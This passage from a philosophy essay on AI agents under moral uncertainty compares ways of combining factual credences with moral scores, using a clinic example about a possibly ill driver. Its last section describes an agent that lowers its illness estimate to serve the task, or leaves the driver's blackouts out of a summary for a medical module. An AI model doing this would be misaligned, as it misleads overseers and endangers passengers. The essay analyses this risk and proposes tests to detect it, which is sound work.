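Szabo and Modgil consider the reversal acceptable, but the comparison with Berkeley doesn't justify it. Men and women at Berkeley applied to different departments, whereas the robot has a single state of mind. Yet it treats act utilitarianism as 60% likely to be correct when considering the left room and 13% likely when considering the right. If these numbers are degrees of belief, they are incoherent.

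The method gives a worse result in the clinic example. Suppose the agent's estimate of the driver's health is unreliable, so the welfare view's judgment of silence gets a reliability of 0.1. The welfare view's weight for silence then falls to 0.13, which raises the score for silence from −12 to about −2.6. Asking still scores −6.4, so the agent now stays silent because it knows too little about the driver, even though its ignorance doesn't make the passengers any safer.

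It is better to record the doubt as factual. Let q be the robot's credence that the blockade will continue, and suppose the insulin is worth nothing if it ends. With the original weights, the left room is worth 0.6q + 0.4 × 4q = 2.2q and the right room is worth 1.2, so the robot goes right if q is below about 0.55. Below that threshold, two-level utilitarianism also favours the right room, because 4q is less than 3, so the robot isn't going against every moral theory it considers.

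Some circumstances, such as the novelty of a situation, may still affect the moral weights. The agent can then adjust the weights once for the whole decision and apply the same weights to every option, which guarantees that it respects unanimity. Separation is still possible, but it is more complicated because the moral part needs information about the circumstances.

### Moral views with their own attitude to risk

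Suppose a villain lets you choose between flipping a coin and rolling a die. If the coin lands heads, the villain kills both Alf and Betty, and if it lands tails, neither dies. If the die comes up even, the villain kills Alf, and if it comes up odd, Betty. Lazar uses this case in *Duty and Doubt* to ask whether there is a morally correct attitude to risk. The expected number of deaths is one either way. A cautious view favors the die, whose worst result is one death, while a view that gives extra weight to the best result favors the coin. If an agent's factual part passed on only the expected number of deaths, its moral part would have no basis for distinguishing the two choices.

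Lazar nevertheless defends weighting moral reasons in proportion to probability, even for someone who believes in strict duties. One argument is that a rule for ignoring chances below 0.01 depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. A 5% chance of dangerous weather consists of many tiny chances of particular winds and temperatures, each of which the rule could let us ignore. Lazar also notes that the agent multiplies probabilities by scores, so a designer who wants a different product can always change the score instead of the probability.

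Some of the scores then depend on what the agent believes. On Lazar's view, a soldier who kills an innocent person does something worse the likelier it seemed that the person was innocent, because taking the greater risk shows less respect. Duties to rescue also depend on information. Someone in the world will die in the next five minutes unless you phone to warn them, but you have no duty to call, because you can't know who it is. In the clinic, silence about an ill driver might score −100 × (1 + p), where p is the agent's credence that the driver is ill. If p is 0.2, that score is −120, and the average for silence falls from −20 to −24. The moral part now needs p as an input, along with the possible outcomes. This doesn't violate the independence condition, because p affects a score and not the credence in a moral view.

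Views that rule out weighing small harms against large ones are harder to accommodate. Many people think that no number of cured headaches could justify letting someone die. If a patient is certain to die without treatment, the headaches count for nothing on this view. But if he might survive without it, curing headaches is worth something in the possibilities where he does. An agent that averages over all the possibilities will then conclude that curing enough headaches outweighs treating him. Lazar thinks a more complicated principle could prevent this, but averaging over the facts first would already have lost the distinction that principle needs.

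*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* uses the same factual model for every moral view but lets each view combine the probabilities differently. In one example, Hal could steal Carla's insulin or wait for a delivery. Under a utilitarian view, each death scores −10 and a plan's score averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so stealing at once (−5) is better than waiting (−8.4). Under an absolute view, any plan with a probability above zero of breaking the law is unacceptable, so Hal must wait, whatever his chance of survival.

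The system judges each plan in hindsight from every outcome it could lead to. At a given outcome, there is an objection to the plan under a moral view if another plan could have led to something better by that view and was expected to do better. Bad luck alone is not grounds for an objection. The system adds up the objections, weighted by the probability of the outcomes they apply to, and picks the plan with the lowest total. Designers can also rank the moral views, so that there can be no objection under a lower-ranked view to a plan that is better by a higher-ranked one.

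The researchers tested this on a longer version of the story, with 200 minutes until Hal's delivery and a decision every ten minutes. They treated Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare as separate views. When the two ranked equally, the chosen plan was to steal, with an objection score of 0.109. When Carla's welfare ranked first, Hal had to wait, because stealing always put her at some risk. Adding an absolute ban on theft, at the same rank as Hal's welfare, raised the score to 0.237 but didn't change the plan. When the ban made an exception for thieves who pay compensation, the score was 0.147 and Hal left as much money as he could.

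These results show that views with incompatible attitudes to risk can share one set of factual credences, so the credences can stay independent of those attitudes. However, the attitudes rule out a design in which the factual part calculates one average and passes it on. The test was small, with 286 combinations of situation and time, and the number of possible histories can grow exponentially, so the researchers recommend the method only for small problems.

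### The order of operations

Even when an agent has every score, the result can depend on the order in which it uses them. In a forum post, the decision theorist Jobst Heitzig distinguishes between scoring each strategy across all the moral views and then picking the one with the best overall score, and finding the best strategy on each view and then choosing among those.

Heitzig scores strategies with a rule that Leonid Hurwicz published in 1951, which needs no credences. It takes the worst score W and the best score B that a strategy gets under any view, then computes hW + (1 − h)B, where h is a number between 0 and 1 that measures caution. In the clinic, this gives −20h for silence, −4 − 4h for asking and −5 − 15h for notifying, so the agent asks if h is above 0.25. Under the other procedure it can't ask, whatever the value of h, because the welfare view nominates notifying, the confidentiality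 view nominates silence, and the final choice is between those two. The procedures still disagree if credences are used to average each option's scores across the views. Comparing the averages for all the options selects asking, at −6.4, while comparing only the two nominees selects notifying, at −11.

Heitzig also describes a rule of Savage's that uses each view's best strategy only as a benchmark. The agent measures how far each option falls short of the best on each view, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Silence falls short by 15 on the welfare view, and notifying falls short by 20 on the confidentiality view. Asking falls short by at most 4 on either view, so the agent asks.

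The order in which an agent handles facts and morals can also matter, if it averages over the facts but assumes the worst about the moral views. Suppose the driver is equally likely to be ill or well. An option scores −10 on the welfare view if the driver is ill, −10 on the confidentiality view if the driver is well, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over health first gives −5 on each view, so the worst case is −5. Taking the worst view first gives −10 whether the driver is ill or well, so the average is −10.

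Designers can deal with all of this by fixing an order, so it only complicates separation. But it limits how much information can be hidden between separate modules. If a welfare module and a confidentiality module each reported only its highest-ranked option, no later stage could find the compromise.

### Moral costs of a mistaken belief

Some philosophers think that morality bears directly on belief. On this view, called moral encroachment, the harm a mistaken belief would do affects how much evidence someone needs for it. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty*, consider a professor whose student says that a classmate sexually assaulted her. It would be a serious moral error to wrongly believe that the classmate is guilty or to wrongly doubt the student. Suspending judgment is also morally risky, because it means not believing her.

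Babic and Johnson King argue that ordinary probability theory already allows for judgments about how bad different errors are. To measure the inaccuracy of credences, one has to decide how bad it is to be confident in a falsehood compared with doubting a truth. They start the agent at the credence where its inaccuracy would be the same whether the claim is true or false. If the two errors are equally bad, that credence is 0.5. So in their view, starting at 0.5 reflects a judgment that the errors are equally bad and isn't neutral.

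When the agent is estimating what share of people have some trait, two positive numbers, α and β, represent its starting opinion. After finding the trait in t of n people, its estimate is

(α + t) / (α + β + n).

An agent has a lower α if wrongly attributing the trait is treated as the worse error, and a lower β if missing it is. Suppose the clinic agent has records of six drivers with similar symptoms, none of whom was ill. With α and β both at 2, its estimate is 2/10 = 0.2. If its designers think false alarms are worse and lower α to 0.5, the same records give 0.5/8.5, or about 0.06. On that estimate, silence has a better moral score than asking. The difference shrinks with more evidence. With 600 drivers, of whom 120 were ill, the estimate is 0.202 when α is 2 and 0.200 when α is 0.5.

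An agent may not know which error is worse. Babic and Johnson King propose representing this moral doubt separately, in a layer above the factual estimate, where the agent has a probability distribution over α and another over β. The agent still updates everything by Bayes' rule, and the designers can add further layers if it is also uncertain about those distributions.

Even with the layers, the agent's moral doubt still depends on the evidence. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to α being 2 and α being 0.5, with β at 2. The first driver it examines is ill, which had a probability of 0.5 on the first hypothesis and 0.2 on the second. Its credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. If α still represents a moral opinion, one medical result has made the agent more confident that false alarms are no worse than missed illnesses, without any assumption that connects medical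 results to moral opinions. The estimates of illness are valid updates from that starting point, but the staff shouldn't read the new distribution over α as the agent's ethics.

If an agent has separate moral scores, it is simpler to leave the harm of mistakes out of its factual estimate. Babic and Johnson King mention weather forecasters who lean towards predicting hurricanes because missing one is much worse than a false alarm. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 10% could instead report 10% and advise people to leave at that level of risk. The clinic agent's moral scores already count the harm of a needless report, so lowering α for the same reason would count it twice. Babic and Johnson King are right that the agent needs a starting point, but its designers can take one from medical statistics. Moral encroachment therefore makes the starting point harder to choose, but the factual and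 moral parts can still be kept apart.

### Pressure from the task

If p is the agent's credence that the driver is ill, silence has a moral score of −60p, while asking scores −6.4 whatever p is. The two are equal when p is 6.4/60, or about 0.107. Below that, silence is the best option morally as well as for the task. An agent whose training rewards silence could therefore lower its estimate from 0.2 to 0.1 and stay silent without violating its moral objective.

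Giving morality more weight doesn't prevent this. In a weighted sum with a moral weight of w, the agent stays silent whenever p is below 0.107 + 0.067/w. When w is 1, the threshold is 0.173, so a small error is enough. When w is 100, it is still above 0.107, and a strict priority for morality puts it at exactly 0.107. The temptation would increase if we adopted Lazar's idea that a wrong is worse the likelier it seemed, because a lower estimate would also make the wrong look less serious.

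Whether the agent gains from the distortion depends on how the designers calculate the moral score during training. Suppose w is 1 and they use the agent's own estimate. An honest agent asks and receives 6 − 6.4 = −0.4. An agent that lowers its estimate to 0.1 stays silent and receives 10 − 6 = 4. If the designers instead score what really happens to the drivers, the silent agent receives 10 − 12 = −2 on average and doesn't gain from the distortion. But crashes are rare and may come months later, so designers will be tempted to use the estimate.

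Rewarding accuracy as well may not be enough. Lowering the estimate from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the expected Brier score, the penalty for inaccuracy, only from 0.16 to 0.17. If one network learned from the sum of all these signals, a gain of 4.4 would easily outweigh a loss of 0.01. The designers should train the estimate on accuracy alone and prevent the other rewards from altering it. Blocking evidence between moral and factual beliefs can make an agent incoherent, but blocking these rewards does not, because the value of silence to the clinic is not evidence about the driver's health. Training the estimate separately won't help if the agent controls what information the estimator receives. For example, an agent that summarises the driver's messages for a separate medical module could leave out the blackouts.

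*The Hard Part Is ∆* (Hughes and Nguyen, 2026) proposes sorting conflicts between values by whether better measurement would resolve them. If it would, engineers should improve the measurement, and if not, the system needs an explicit moral policy. The clinic case doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a conclusive scan has a 0.8 chance of showing that the driver is well, in which case both views favour silence, and a 0.2 chance of leaving the conflict in place.

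Their safeguards against rationalisation are more useful here. The system must choose its rule and its answer before it writes any explanation, record the decision in fixed fields instead of free prose, and choose the same rule when testers vary the case in controlled ways. Hughes and Nguyen give no evidence of how often trained systems distort their estimates to suit a task, and the arithmetic above shows only when they would gain by doing so.

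The clinic's staff could adapt the last safeguard to test whether the agent's estimate of illness depends on the task. They would keep the driver's records the same, change the task value of silence from 10 to 0 and then to 30, and see whether the estimate changed. This would catch an agent that adjusts its estimate case by case. It wouldn't catch one that had learned in training to underestimate illness in every case, since its estimate would stay at 0.1 whatever the task value. To find that fault, the staff would have to compare the agent's estimates with later diagnoses. If the agent gave a group of drivers a 0.1 chance of illness and a fifth of them turned out to be ill, its estimates were too low.
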